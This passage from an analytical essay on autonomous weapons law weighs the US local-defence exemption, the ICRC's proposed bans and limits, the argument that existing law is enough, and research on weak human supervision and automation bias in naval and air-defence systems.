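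Some reports suggested that the two sides had discussed an exception for missile defence, but they call for caution because Just Security's account of the dispute mentions none. If the reports are right, the idea of a defensive category appeals even to a company that refuses to support other autonomous weapons. They would not show how far the company thought the category extended, since "missile defence" can mean a gun that protects one ship or interceptors that protect a continent. A close-in gun already runs on simple rules and has no obvious use for a language model, so an exception for Claude would more likely have concerned warning, analysis or planning.

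The June memorandum probably responds to this dispute. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on. If the Pentagon enforces that rule, suppliers will have little say over whether a system sold for missile defence is used only for that purpose.

### What the case depends on

The argument from the frigate depends on its gun's short range, but neither version of the directive defines "local". Scharre and Horowitz include Aegis and Patriot among their defensive systems, and both can fire missiles that reach well over 100 kilometres. In that usage, "local" describes what is being protected, not the area in which the weapon may attack. A missile with a range of 150 kilometres covers 10,000 times the area that the frigate's gun does. The case for the gun applies to the missile only if something else, such as better identification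 or a person's approval, makes up for the difference.

This view also depends on the targets being unoccupied. The 2012 ban on selecting humans and the 2023 limit to materiel both allow attacks on occupied vehicles, since a weapon can target a tank or an aircraft as equipment and still kill its crew. Kallenborn called this part of the rule vague. Limiting the exemption to missiles, shells and drones would fit the moral argument better, but it would exclude the crewed fast attack boats that newer versions of Phalanx can engage.

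The argument that humans are too slow to approve each shot holds only at certain moments, but the Pentagon grants the exemption when it develops and fields the weapon. A gun meant to defend against saturation attacks remains exempt on a quiet day, when its crew could easily approve each shot. It stays in manual mode then because of the captain's orders and the crew's habits, which vary from ship to ship and can change quickly. Human supervision also depends on the crew, because a rule can require a console and an off switch but cannot guarantee that the operator is paying attention.

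## The view that limits should follow target, place, time and supervision

The Pentagon's directive exempts some weapons from senior review because their purpose is local defence, but it never defines how far "local" extends. The ICRC avoids this problem by proposing a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and place limits on all others that don't depend on whether a weapon defends or attacks.

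Since 2015 the ICRC has urged governments to agree on limits, but at first it did not say whether these should be law, policy or shared practice. In a position paper, the ICRC (2021) favoured binding rules. It developed the legal argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (ICRC, 2025), published in October and reissued in December. In August 2026 it proposed treaty wording.

### Two bans and a set of limits

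The first ban would cover unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to firing blind. It is mainly concerned about machine-learning software, especially if it keeps changing after activation, and swarms that behave in ways nobody programmed.

The second ban would cover weapons that target people. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to raise it may look alike to a sensor. Governments also disagree about what a white flag means. France and Belgium regard it as surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to talk. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to reducing a decision about someone's life to a match between sensor data and a profile.

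This ban depends on what triggers the weapon, not on who dies. The wording that the ICRC proposed in August 2026 covers weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", or by a target profile that represents people. A missile that matches a frigate's radar signature is therefore outside the ban, even if it would kill a hundred sailors. The ICRC accepts that its ethical concerns extend to any autonomous weapon that endangers people, but it finds them most acute where people are the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini are stricter and want a person to approve each attack on an inhabited target. The Holy See is also stricter. According to the UN (2026) transcript, it told the CCW expert group that a ban should also cover weapons likely to kill civilians incidentally.

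The limits on the remaining weapons have become stricter since 2021, except on supervision.

| Limit | ICRC in 2021 | ICRC in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | For example, only military objectives by nature | Only military objectives by nature |
| Duration and area | Limited | Limited |
| Scale | Limited | Limited, including the number of engagements |
| Situation | For example, only where civilians and civilian objects are absent | Only where civilians and civilian objects are absent |
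| Supervision | Effective supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation | The same as far as feasible; otherwise the weapon must destroy or neutralise itself |

The ICRC modelled these limits on how armed forces already use most autonomous weapons. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says the ICRC's aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons". The proposal would mostly make existing good practices mandatory, which makes it easier for navies to accept than a general ban. It would also prevent them from abandoning those practices under pressure.

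### Judging every possible strike in advance

The argument for these limits is that a person must judge whether an attack is lawful, because the rules on attacks bind people, not machines. Once the weapon is activated, nobody decides on individual strikes, so the commander has to judge every possible strike beforehand, for the whole area and period. According to the ICRC, this is possible only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

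The ICRC counts each engagement as an attack that begins at activation. It cites the 1996 protocol on landmines, which applies several rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine. The commander must weigh expected civilian harm strike by strike, unless the strikes contribute to the same military advantage. If a navy sends loitering munitions against the radars of one air-defence system, for example, each strike can count towards the advantage of disabling the system. The commander has to justify each possible strike separately if the navy sends a drone to hit whatever warship it finds.

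A simple calculation shows how quickly a judgement made at launch can become outdated. Suppose that merchant ships sail in random directions and are evenly distributed over the sea. The expected number that will be inside a weapon's area at some point while it is active is

*N* = *ρ*(*A* + *Pvt*/π)

where *ρ* is the number of ships per square kilometre, *A* the area, *P* its perimeter, *v* the ships' speed and *t* the time. The first term counts ships already there at activation, and the second counts those that enter later.

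A drone might search a square of 50 by 50 kilometres in a remote ocean with one ship per 10,000 square kilometres, sailing at 28 kilometres per hour. The expected number of ships in the square would be 0.25 at launch, but about 1.3 would be there at some point during a six-hour flight, so a commander who checked the area just before launch would miss most of them. Reducing the search to a square of 20 by 20 kilometres for one hour cuts the number to about 0.1. Limits on area and time therefore reinforce each other. Ireland similarly argued at the expert group's final session that an operator's assessment of a target degrades as a system operates over more space and time (the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript).

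The argument does not determine how strict the limits should be. In a SIPRI study, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) concluded that lawful use requires people to be able to foresee a weapon's effects, manage its operation within the rules, and trace what it does back to those responsible. They also found that the law has no general rule on how much human involvement this takes.

Governments may disagree because they interpret the law differently. If the law regulates only effects, any combination of people and machines is acceptable as long as the expected harm is lawful, and a sufficiently accurate weapon could search a large area for weeks. If the law also requires people to make the judgements themselves, better accuracy cannot remove that requirement. The ICRC takes the second position. Its limits have some value under the first interpretation too, because less can change between launch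 and strike, which reduces mistakes.

The ICRC does not propose a maximum number of hours, square kilometres or strikes, so a government could call six months a limited duration and claim to comply.

### The warship and the bus

The most specific limit restricts targets to military objectives by nature. It excludes objects that qualify only through their location, purpose or use, such as the ICRC's examples of a hill, a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross, and a hotel temporarily housing soldiers. Their status depends on circumstances that may change before the weapon strikes, or on enemy intentions, which a sensor cannot measure. The First Additional Protocol also requires that an object normally used by civilians be presumed civilian in case of doubt.

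A commander who classifies a warship as a military objective at launch will almost certainly still be right when the missile arrives, but the bus in the ICRC's example carries soldiers only for a time and may be back in civilian use by then. Better recognition software would not help, because the bus looks the same in either use.

The restriction is not perfect even for warships. A warship that has surrendered is protected from attack, but its radar signature does not change. The restriction would also rule out some lawful targets. A freighter carrying the enemy's ammunition is a military objective because of its use, so a person could order an attack on it, but an autonomous weapon could not search for it. A ship's gun in automatic mode could not fire on fishing boats with gunmen aboard, even while they were approaching to attack. Commercial drones carrying explosives are a harder case,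 because the same model may be filming for a news channel.

### Applying the limits to a gun, a drone and a mine

A Phalanx gun in automatic mode can meet all the limits. It fires at missiles and reaches about 1.5 kilometres, its drum holds enough rounds for about ten targets, and an operator can stop it. None of these facts depends on its defensive purpose. If a captain left the gun in automatic mode for 90 days in a shipping lane, it would still be defending the ship, but it would breach the limits on duration and situation.

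A strike drone could also meet the limits, despite being offensive. The ICRC says that users can manage the risk to civilians more easily on the high seas "far from shipping lanes or fishing areas", or where they can legitimately keep civilians out. Suppose a navy closes a small area of sea, warns shipping and uses aircraft to check that the area is empty. It then launches a drone that responds only to one class of warship, can strike once, searches for an hour and destroys itself if its link to an operator fails. On the ICRC's criteria, this drone would be more acceptable than the gun in the shipping lane.

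The closure has to keep ships out in practice. Under the San Remo Manual, the law of naval warfare applies equally inside and outside such a zone, so a tanker that ignores the warning is still a civilian ship. The navy would have to watch the boundary during the search, which is much easier for one hour than for six.

Most mines do not meet these limits. A moored contact mine responds to any hull that touches it, stays active for months and is unsupervised. A minefield around a navy's own closed port may satisfy the requirement that civilians be absent, but a freighter would still set off the mines just as a warship would. Under this view, the minefield's purpose makes no difference, though it would matter most to someone who defends the local-defence category.

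A torpedo mine like CAPTOR fits this view better because it responds to submarines, which are military objectives by nature. Since nobody can supervise it under water, the ICRC would require it to destroy or neutralise itself. It would also need a backup that stops it from working as an autonomous weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose. A battery that runs down months later would probably not be enough. The ICRC adds that these mechanisms do not by themselves fulfil the duty to take precautions, so the user would still have to choose a suitable place and time.

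Navies that rely on mines have reason to resist this result. The CCW expert group's December 2025 text left open the possibility of later excluding certain types of weapon from its definition, and naval mines would be an obvious candidate. If they were excluded, the new rules would not cover the autonomous weapons that have most often harmed merchant ships.

### What landmines taught

The ICRC cites landmines as evidence that governments can regulate weapons triggered by their victims. Governments first restricted mines in a 1980 CCW protocol, which they strengthened in 1996 by requiring measures such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. Most governments still found the restrictions inadequate for mines triggered by people, and in 1997 they agreed to ban those. Anti-vehicle mines remained lawful. The ICRC would likewise ban autonomous weapons that target people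 and restrict those that target objects.

The precedent supports the ban better than it supports the restrictions. Fences and timers did not protect civilians well enough from anti-personnel mines, and the ICRC's second category also relies on limits of place and time. The ICRC would have to reply that objects are easier to classify than people, and that ships and missiles rarely enter a weapon's area by accident, as farmers enter minefields. This is plausible for missiles but less so for merchant ships, as the drone calculation suggests.

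The landmine ban also shows the limits of a treaty that military powers do not join. The ICRC says that the ban greatly reduced the number of victims but did not eliminate the mines, because those powers are reluctant to give them up before potential adversaries do. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving. The ICRC considers early bans more successful and cites the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which governments adopted before anyone had fielded such weapons. That example fits autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC regards as largely undeveloped, but not ship defences or loitering munitions, which are already in service.

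The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 is a better model for the restrictions. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition detects and engages a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Governments have therefore accepted a numerical limit in a rule on weapons that find their own targets. The ICRC has not yet proposed such a limit for autonomous weapons.

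### Stop Killer Robots

The Stop Killer Robots campaign also wants a treaty that combines bans and restrictions, but it starts from the principle of meaningful human control. Its policy page, *Our policies*, calls for a ban on weapons whose location or duration of operation the user cannot limit, and on those whose target type or area could change during a mission without human approval. This ban would cover drifting mines and probably moored mines with no timer. The ICRC's proposed restrictions would have a similar effect on most mines.

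Stop Killer Robots would ban weapons that use sensors to target people, even if a person controls them. Its *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) argues that fencing and marking an area would not solve the problem, because wounded or surrendering soldiers could still be inside. The campaign also objects that such weapons reduce people to data points, an objection that would apply even if everyone in the area were a lawful target.

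The campaign Stop Killer Robots takes a position close to the ICRC's on targeting objects. In a statement to the expert group, Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed a restriction to military objectives by nature because tanks and munitions are far easier to identify than combatants. Under the campaign's proposals, a ship's gun could remain lawful if the crew understood both the weapon and the surroundings. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) raises the concern that the talks' focus on legal compliance plays down human control. The ICRC pointed out that the expert group's draft of July 2026 contained neither the ban on targeting people nor the restriction to military objectives by nature.

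### Lawful defence in crowded waters

Limits designed to protect civilians might prevent a warship from defending itself where civilians are nearby. The African members of the CCW, which support negotiations, told the expert group in August 2026 that restrictions should not constrain the technologies states need for legitimate defence, according to the UN transcript. A navy escorting tankers through the Strait of Hormuz could argue more specifically that it most needs automatic fire in the places where civilians are most likely to be present.

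The limits apply only to autonomous fire. A crew could still use the gun in manual mode, which is usually fast enough against a single subsonic missile.

Short activation also reduces the number of civilian ships at risk. With one merchant ship per 100 square kilometres, the formula gives about 0.9 ships entering the gun's effective range in an hour, but only 0.14 in five minutes. These figures are probably too high, because merchant ships tend to keep away from warships. A crew that can see the traffic and activates the gun only when an attack is likely would therefore often meet the requirement that civilians be absent. But in a strait ten times as busy, the five-minute figure rises to 1.4. Shells that miss also fly beyond the gun's effective range, so the crew has to consider a larger area.

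This leaves the case of several missiles heading for a convoy while merchant ships are close by. Read literally, the ICRC's 2025 wording would prohibit automatic fire because merchant ships are present, even though the gun is protecting them. The ICRC limits its supervision requirement to what is feasible, but not its requirement that civilians be absent. In its 2021 paper, the ICRC asks people to compare an autonomous weapon with a person using another weapon against a chosen target, but here the realistic alternative may be that nobody stops the missiles.

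The ban on unpredictable weapons could also hamper defence. The ICRC says weapons that incorporate machine learning are likely to be unpredictable. A future ship's gun might need trained software to tell attack drones from helicopters in an infrared image, which a speed limit cannot do. The ICRC's reasoning is strongest against software that changes after activation. A fixed recognition program that the navy has tested under realistic conditions could be predictable enough, even if nobody can explain every result.

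More careful drafting could answer most of the objection. A treaty could allow automatic fire near civilians if the target is an uncrewed incoming weapon, the crew has no feasible slower alternative and the expected civilian harm is not excessive. This would make defence part of the test again, but only as a narrow exception for a particular attack, whereas the American directive exempts the weapon itself. In March 2026 the ICRC asked that the text add "additional specific measures" to existing law, which leaves room for such a clause.

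## The view that existing law suffices and no special line is needed

The ICRC asks governments to add specific limits on autonomous weapons to international humanitarian law. The United States, Russia, India and Türkiye answer, in different ways, that the law already governs every weapon. On this view, there is no need to exempt a ship's gun used for local defence or specially prohibit a strike drone, because the same rules bind the users of both.

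### What the four governments say

Russia puts the view most plainly. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate sees no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions and wants each state to decide how people control its weapons. Russia still lists limits on targets, area, time and scale among the ways to keep a weapon under control, according to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), an analysis published by a research centre at the US military academy. These limits are nearly the same as the ICRC's, but Russia and the ICRC disagree about whether a state may leave them out.

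India took a similar position on those four limits. India's *Statements/Interventions during the First Session of GGE on LAWS* (2025) asks that they apply only "where appropriate and feasible", and that the text refer to human judgement but not human control. India's *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) would ban fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law, and let each state regulate the rest. It would also exclude uncrewed vehicles and any weapon already in use with a person in or on the loop, and regulate only weapons designed for use against humans. These exclusions would exempt supervised ship's guns and probably most anti-ship drones. India therefore draws lines, but not between defence and offence. The exclusion for weapons already in use favours existing weapons, since a new gun could face rules that an older gun with the same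 supervision would not.

The United States has held since at least 2017 that the law of war is a "robust and appropriate framework" for all weapons, according to a Department of Defense copy of its working paper. In March 2026 its delegates rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). They argue that no single threshold suits every weapon and mission. The article gives the example of a defensive counter-drone system under heavy threat, which may need less human input at the time than a loitering munition in a city. A flexible standard can therefore treat defence more leniently, but only by degree. The Americans also accept that governments have not finished working out what the existing rules require. In September they proposed further work on that question and a voluntary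 exchange of national practice. In November they again preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, the legal news site Jurist reported.

Türkiye, whose company STM makes the Kargu-2 drone, joined the consensus on the expert group's final report in September but listed reservations. A United Nations transcript records its understanding that the report creates no new obligations and does not require constant direct control. Türkiye also reads one paragraph as allowing autonomous "self-protection" within limits a person has authorised beforehand. This reading is close to the Pentagon's exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and is open to the same objection.

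Russia, India and the United States also expect autonomy to spare civilians by making weapons more precise. The contrast between the CAPTOR torpedo mine and a contact mine gives this some support. *No New Rules Needed* objects that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in Ukraine in 2025, a 120 per cent rise in casualties over 2024. But people steer many of those drones, including the fibre-optic ones that Russian operators have used to hunt civilians. The figures show that precise weapons do not restrain forces that mean to hit civilians, but they show little about whether an autonomous weapon makes more mistakes than a person trying to obey the law.

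### Attacks "in offence or in defence"

The legal argument starts from Article 49 of the First Additional Protocol, under which violence counts as an attack whether it is "in offence or in defence". Of the four governments, only Russia has joined the Protocol, but the San Remo Manual uses the same definition for war at sea. The definition keeps the rules on how to fight separate from the question of who is in the right. An invader's frigate that shoots down a missile is acting in defence, and the navy that launched the missile may be defending its country, so both would claim any looser rules for defensive fire.

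Existing law still takes account of the defender's situation. It requires only feasible precautions, which may be few for a crew under attack, and it treats saving a frigate and its crew as a large advantage in the proportionality test. A captain may therefore be allowed to fire in defence of the ship even if stray shells could hit a fishing boat, though the same risk would be excessive in a strike on a minor patrol craft. An exemption for local defence would then be redundant unless it covered attacks the law forbids, which it could not make lawful.

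That reasoning refutes any claim that defensive fire is lawful because it is defensive. It does not undermine the American directive, which exempts local defence from senior review but does not change the law that applies. Article 49 also does not prevent governments from agreeing on a new rule that depends on purpose. The 1907 mine convention contains such a rule, a ban on laying mines solely to intercept commercial shipping, although its loophole makes it a discouraging example. The expert group's chair recorded in September that the group had declined to make its definition of autonomous weapons depend on what a system was designed for.

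### Sari on verifying the target

A government that relies on existing law has to explain how a commander who does not know the target can obey it. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, offers an explanation based on the attacker's duty, in Article 57 of the Protocol, to do everything feasible to verify a target. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, finds four tasks in this duty:

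- gathering information about the object;
- judging how reliable the information is;
- deciding what the object is in law;
- confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that meets that description.

The duty concerns a particular object, and when a commander activates a searching weapon, there is no particular object yet. The commander can decide that a whole category, such as mobile rocket launchers, is a military objective, but the weapon has to determine whether the object its sensor detects is a launcher or a lorry. Sari concludes that nobody can complete the duty at activation.

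The ICRC wants commanders to judge each possible strike at the time it arises, and holds that people may not delegate legal judgements to machines. According to Sari, anyone who applies this ban on delegation consistently must conclude that no autonomous weapon can ever be lawful, which the ICRC does not believe. Sari would therefore drop the ban, arguing that Article 57 specifies who is responsible without restricting the tools they may use, and that a weapon that does not fire below a set level of confidence complies with the rule that doubtful objects count as civilian.

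The ICRC could answer that if a navy has closed an area of sea and established that only enemy warships are inside, it has in effect verified whatever its weapon will find there. The dilemma would then be serious only where the commander does not know what the area contains, and the ICRC would mostly forbid the weapon there anyway.

Sari compares two Israeli weapons to show how the machine's share of the work can grow. Harpy recognises a radar by its emissions, the feature that defines the category, and strikes at once. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with image recognition. If a user sent it to search for several kinds of vehicle, it would rely on learned visual features that stand in for the legal category, and it would also have to rank targets and track the chosen one. By the same test, Harpy applies its commander's decision more directly than Phalanx, a defensive gun that identifies missiles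 by speed and course, which are also stand-ins. This matters less because an operator supervises Phalanx and few other things fly like a missile.

On Sari's argument, the law still limits how navies use autonomous weapons. If a person could verify the target better in the time available, the duty to do "everything feasible" normally requires that person's involvement. A crew facing one subsonic missile may therefore have a legal duty to stay in manual mode. In a saturation attack, where human checks would lead to the loss of the ship, the law could allow the gun to do all four tasks if it is reliable enough. Existing law thus comes close to the result that defenders of the local-defence category want, without needing the category.

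Proportionality is harder to delegate because nobody can estimate the harm around a target before the weapon has found one. Sari sees three solutions. The weapon can return the decision to a person, make the assessment itself (which present systems cannot do well), or break off the attack whenever civilians might be at risk. Breaking off would often be practical at sea, where there are no houses or roads around the target, but on land it would leave the weapon little to attack.

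### Is the sea an easier setting?

A warship in open water is large, military by nature and often recognisable by its radar or engine noise. Using some offensive weapons at sea may therefore be easier to justify than firing in defence beside a busy shipping lane.

A drone that scans 1,800 square kilometres per flight and mistakes one merchant ship in a hundred for a target would attack a merchant ship about once every 550 flights over an ocean with one such ship per 10,000 square kilometres. In a strait with one per ten square kilometres, it would pass over 180 merchant ships per flight, and the chance of at least one wrong attack would be about 84 per cent if errors were independent. A ship's gun in the same strait, with an effective range of 1.5 kilometres, would have on average 0.7 merchant ships within range at any moment, besides any fishing boats. If the gun is set to fire at small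 boats as well as missiles, it is harder to justify than the drone in the empty ocean. But if the crew restricts it to missiles, merchant ships no longer resemble its targets, and the main dangers are stray shells and firing on passing aircraft.

Merchant ships are hard to classify because their legal status can depend on what they do. Under the San Remo Manual, an enemy merchant ship becomes a lawful target if, for example, it carries military supplies, sails in a convoy with enemy warships or resists a search. A freighter in a convoy may look the same as one that is just nearby. Neutral merchant ships suspected of breaking a blockade are protected unless they clearly refuse to stop after a warning, which a drone cannot establish if it has no way to warn them. A commander who follows existing law would therefore have to limit most weapons that search for targets to attacking warships, much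 as the ICRC proposes.

Navies have not always accepted such a restriction, and have broken general rules of the sea when a useful weapon could not easily obey them. The London Protocol of 1936 forbade submarines to sink merchant ships without first bringing the people aboard to safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Submarines could seldom do this without exposing themselves, and in the Second World War Germany, Britain and the United States all sank ships without warning. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had breached the protocol, but did not base his sentence on the breach, because the British and Americans had done the same.

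Neutral warships may match the profile of enemy ones. Greece, Portugal and Türkiye all sail frigates based on the German MEKO 200 design, so a seeker could not distinguish one country's ships from another's by hull alone. A neutral's frigate is military but not a lawful target. The attacker would need a more specific identifier, such as the signal of a radar fitted only to the enemy's ships, or would have to know that no neutral warships were in the area.

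**Surrender** is rarer. The US Navy's legal handbook lists signs such as hauling down the flag, stopping engines and answering the attacker's signals, or taking to the lifeboats, and few seekers could recognise these. An ordinary anti-ship missile cannot recognise them either, but it flies for minutes and is launched shortly after a person has seen or located the target, whereas a drone may search for hours. The most likely failure is a salvo in which the first drone cripples a ship and the second arrives while the crew is abandoning it.

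A gun that fires only at missiles has almost none of these problems, and Article 49 does not change that. But this is because of what the gun targets, not because its purpose is defensive.

### Each state as its own judge

Austria told the September meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" risks undermining the law. The military manuals that Sari collects differ on how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain demand reasonable certainty, Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only where doubt is substantial, and the United States requires a good-faith belief. People can apply such phrases loosely, but a programmer has to set a threshold. A drone that fired at 60 per cent confidence would satisfy Norway's wording and probably not France's. Sari thinks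 no fixed threshold exists, because the required certainty varies with the military advantage and the harm a mistake would cause. Each navy would then choose its own threshold, and few would publish it.

Existing law differs from navy to navy, even in the same crowded sea, and Türkiye's reservations widen those differences. Türkiye holds that the final report's mandatory wording binds each state only to the extent of that state's existing obligations, and that agreeing to the report does not make its rules customary law. States' legal reviews of new weapons would also follow their national obligations.

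Defenders of the existing law can answer that states also judge their own weapons under specific treaties. The word "limited" in the ICRC's proposed rule on duration would need interpretation, just as "feasible" does in existing law. Courts can also enforce general rules. In a case over the shelling of Dubrovnik, judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia looked for credible intelligence that there were military targets in the Old Town and found none. Singapore warned in September that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out.

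The last point is the strongest, since all four governments have forces that matter to any such treaty. The comparison with specific treaties is weaker. Under the 1907 convention's one-hour limit for unanchored mines, a live mine found drifting the next day is evidence of a breach, whatever the layer intended. To show that the layer failed to take feasible precautions, an investigator would need the records, held by the crew's own navy, of what the crew knew, what alternatives it had and why it chose this weapon. A neutral state could check a fixed limit on how long a drone may search by comparing the times of launch and impact, though such a limit would not end disputes.

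## The view that defensive systems have already weakened human control

The American exemption for local defence and the argument from existing law both rely on an operator who can stop the weapon. The international politics scholars Ingvild Bode, Tom Watts and Hendrik Huelss doubt that this operator has much control. They argue that over decades of air defence, operators have gone from choosing targets to supervising computers that select them, and that governments have quietly come to regard supervision as enough. On this view, exempting defensive weapons because a person supervises them would write a low standard of human control into the rules.

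### How a practice becomes a standard

Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, argued that the way armed forces use weapons can create norms outside formal negotiation. Such a norm is weaker than customary law, which requires a widespread practice that states follow because they believe they are legally bound to. The norm requires only that some group of states shares a sense of what is appropriate, even if they never discussed or intended it.

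*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) applies this idea to air defence. As missiles became faster, designers automated detection and tracking, and then firing. Each upgrade was a small step that left a person at the console. The systems spread widely, and by one estimate more than 45 states operate about 2,000 close-in weapons on ships.

Officials could then point to the person at the console as proof of human control. In 2014 a British defence minister told Parliament that a human had to authorise every release of weapons, even from Phalanx. If the Royal Navy ever used the gun's automatic mode, "authorise" must have included switching that mode on. A 1987 American law requires an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic missile defences use lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked for years on the US Army's Patriot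 system, thinks little more than "a warm body" at the console has been enough to meet the requirement.

Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to be under meaningful human control, because they work within tight limits, fire at munitions and let a person override them. Bode and Watts support the campaign's call for a treaty but disagree with this assessment. They divide human control into the design of the weapon, the conditions of its use, and the interaction between operator and machine. They consider the interaction decisive, whereas the campaign relied mostly on the design and the conditions.

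Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, finds the same reduced standard in loitering munitions, which at least 15 militaries operate. Most manufacturers say that a person approves or supervises each attack, but many also hint that their weapons could attack without that oversight. The use of this standard for strike weapons is the strongest reason to worry about exempting defensive systems. Supporters of local defence accept a few seconds of supervision because a ship's gun has a short range and fires at missiles. The phrase "human on the loop" doesn't specify range or target, so companies selling strike drones can use it too.

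### Why operators stop deciding

Time is the most obvious constraint on human control. Bode and Watts report that several short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, can fire at a target about six seconds after detecting it. On the five-level scale that Amoroso and Tamburrini also use, a weapon that waits for approval ranks higher for human control than one that allows only a veto. Bode and Watts argue that this difference can disappear at such speeds, because an operator with a few seconds to decide will tend to approve whatever the computer proposes.

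Six seconds is the machine's fastest reaction time, but operators sometimes have longer. The Patriot crew that mistakenly shot down a British jet in 2003 had about a minute, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it. An operator may act on wrong advice, for example by approving an attack on a friendly aircraft, or may miss a real threat because the system gave no alert. British investigators found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

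Operators also lose skill. Someone who only monitors a system has almost nothing to do for hours and then has to take over at the hardest moment, without recent practice. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army was so confident in Patriot's automatic mode that it cut the crews' training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. That confidence rested partly on poor official statistics, which credited Patriot with destroying 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report put the share below 9 per cent.

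Displays can hide the reasons for a classification. Patriot's computer sorts contacts into aircraft and several kinds of missile, using criteria such as flight profile and point of origin, and shows each one as a symbol on a screen. The symbol alone doesn't tell the operator how well the contact fitted its category. The Army knew the classification was unreliable but, expecting a software fix, did not warn crews properly, and operators who doubted a symbol had little to check it against.

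These problems reinforce one another, since a less skilled crew has more reason to trust the computer and a hurried crew has less chance to check the data behind a symbol on the display. They affect some weapons more than others. No crew can know Patriot's more than 3.5 million lines of code in detail, but a crew can quickly learn the handful of tests that Phalanx applies. Bode and Watts's complaint about complexity therefore fits large air defence systems better than the close-in gun, where the main difficulty is lack of time.

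### How Bode and Watts studied the systems

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are close-in weapons, 11 defend a wider area and six are designed to stop ballistic missiles. Bode and Watts deliberately included Phalanx and Iron Dome, which others considered unproblematic, as well as systems that had shot down airliners. They used only public sources, mainly manufacturers' advertising, defence ministries' factsheets, think-tank reports, news articles and existing databases. For each system they recorded the automated functions and how these had changed over time. Where they could, they also recorded its response time and the number of targets it can handle at once, as rough indicators of how much the operator can do.

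Bode and Watts then examined five failures, because inquiries and journalists had described the operators' role in them more fully than any catalogue could. Three were the shooting down of airliners, by an American system in 1988, a Russian-made system in 2014 and an Iranian-operated system in 2020. In the other two, Patriot batteries shot down allied jets in 2003. Bode and Watts judged whether the operators understood how the system selected targets, knew enough about the situation and could question the system's output, but did not score the degree of control.

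This method can show how supervision fails, but not how often. No public inquiry follows when an operator cancels a mistaken engagement, so successful supervision is largely missing from the evidence. Five failures also cannot show whether crews with less automation would have done better.

Only one of the five cases involved a ship, and none involved a close-in gun. The evidence on ships' guns comes from the catalogue, and manufacturers and ministries have reasons to exaggerate autonomy in advertising and play it down in diplomacy. Bode and Watts acknowledge this, and also that the rules under which crews use the weapons are mostly secret. Watts added in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry in 2023, that public sources are generally not enough to verify the operator's role in authorising a strike.

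Some of the cases also don't fit the argument well. The crew of the Aegis cruiser shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988 because they misread or disregarded their instruments, which is closer to trusting the system too little than too much. Bode and Watts blame the complexity of working with the system instead. They also think the Iranian crew in 2020 was probably operating its missile system manually. The two Patriot cases best support the argument about automation bias.

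The claim about norms is harder to test. Governments keep buying and upgrading these systems without debating the operator's role, and Bode and Watts infer from this that they accept weak control. But governments did respond to failures. After 1988 the US Navy spent seven years on research and redesigned the Aegis displays, and after 2003 the US Army tightened the rules for firing Patriot. Bode and Watts call such changes tactical, since nobody reconsidered the automation itself. That is fair, but by that standard, little short of halting further automation would count as evidence against the norm.

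### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can test part of the mechanism. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Each cadet identified a target in a fictional military scenario, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. Accepting bad advice from the algorithm suggests automation bias, while rejecting good advice from it suggests the opposite error, algorithm aversion. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, who had done the same experiment earlier.

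The cadets were less prone to these errors than the public and adjusted their trust better to the quality of the advice. This is some evidence against the idea that military life makes people defer to machines. The evidence is limited because 293 of the 529 cadets invited did not complete the survey, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. Independent judgement was also easier in this task than at an air defence console, because the cadets were not under fire and formed their own view before seeing the algorithm's advice, while a Patriot operator starts with the computer's classification.

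Civilian research suggests that automation bias depends heavily on the setting. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. It appeared most clearly among online workers paid to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker bias or none. Sailors know their work and have strong reasons to get it right, so laboratory results may overstate the bias on a warship. However, harder tasks increase the bias, and identifying a contact in combat is very hard.

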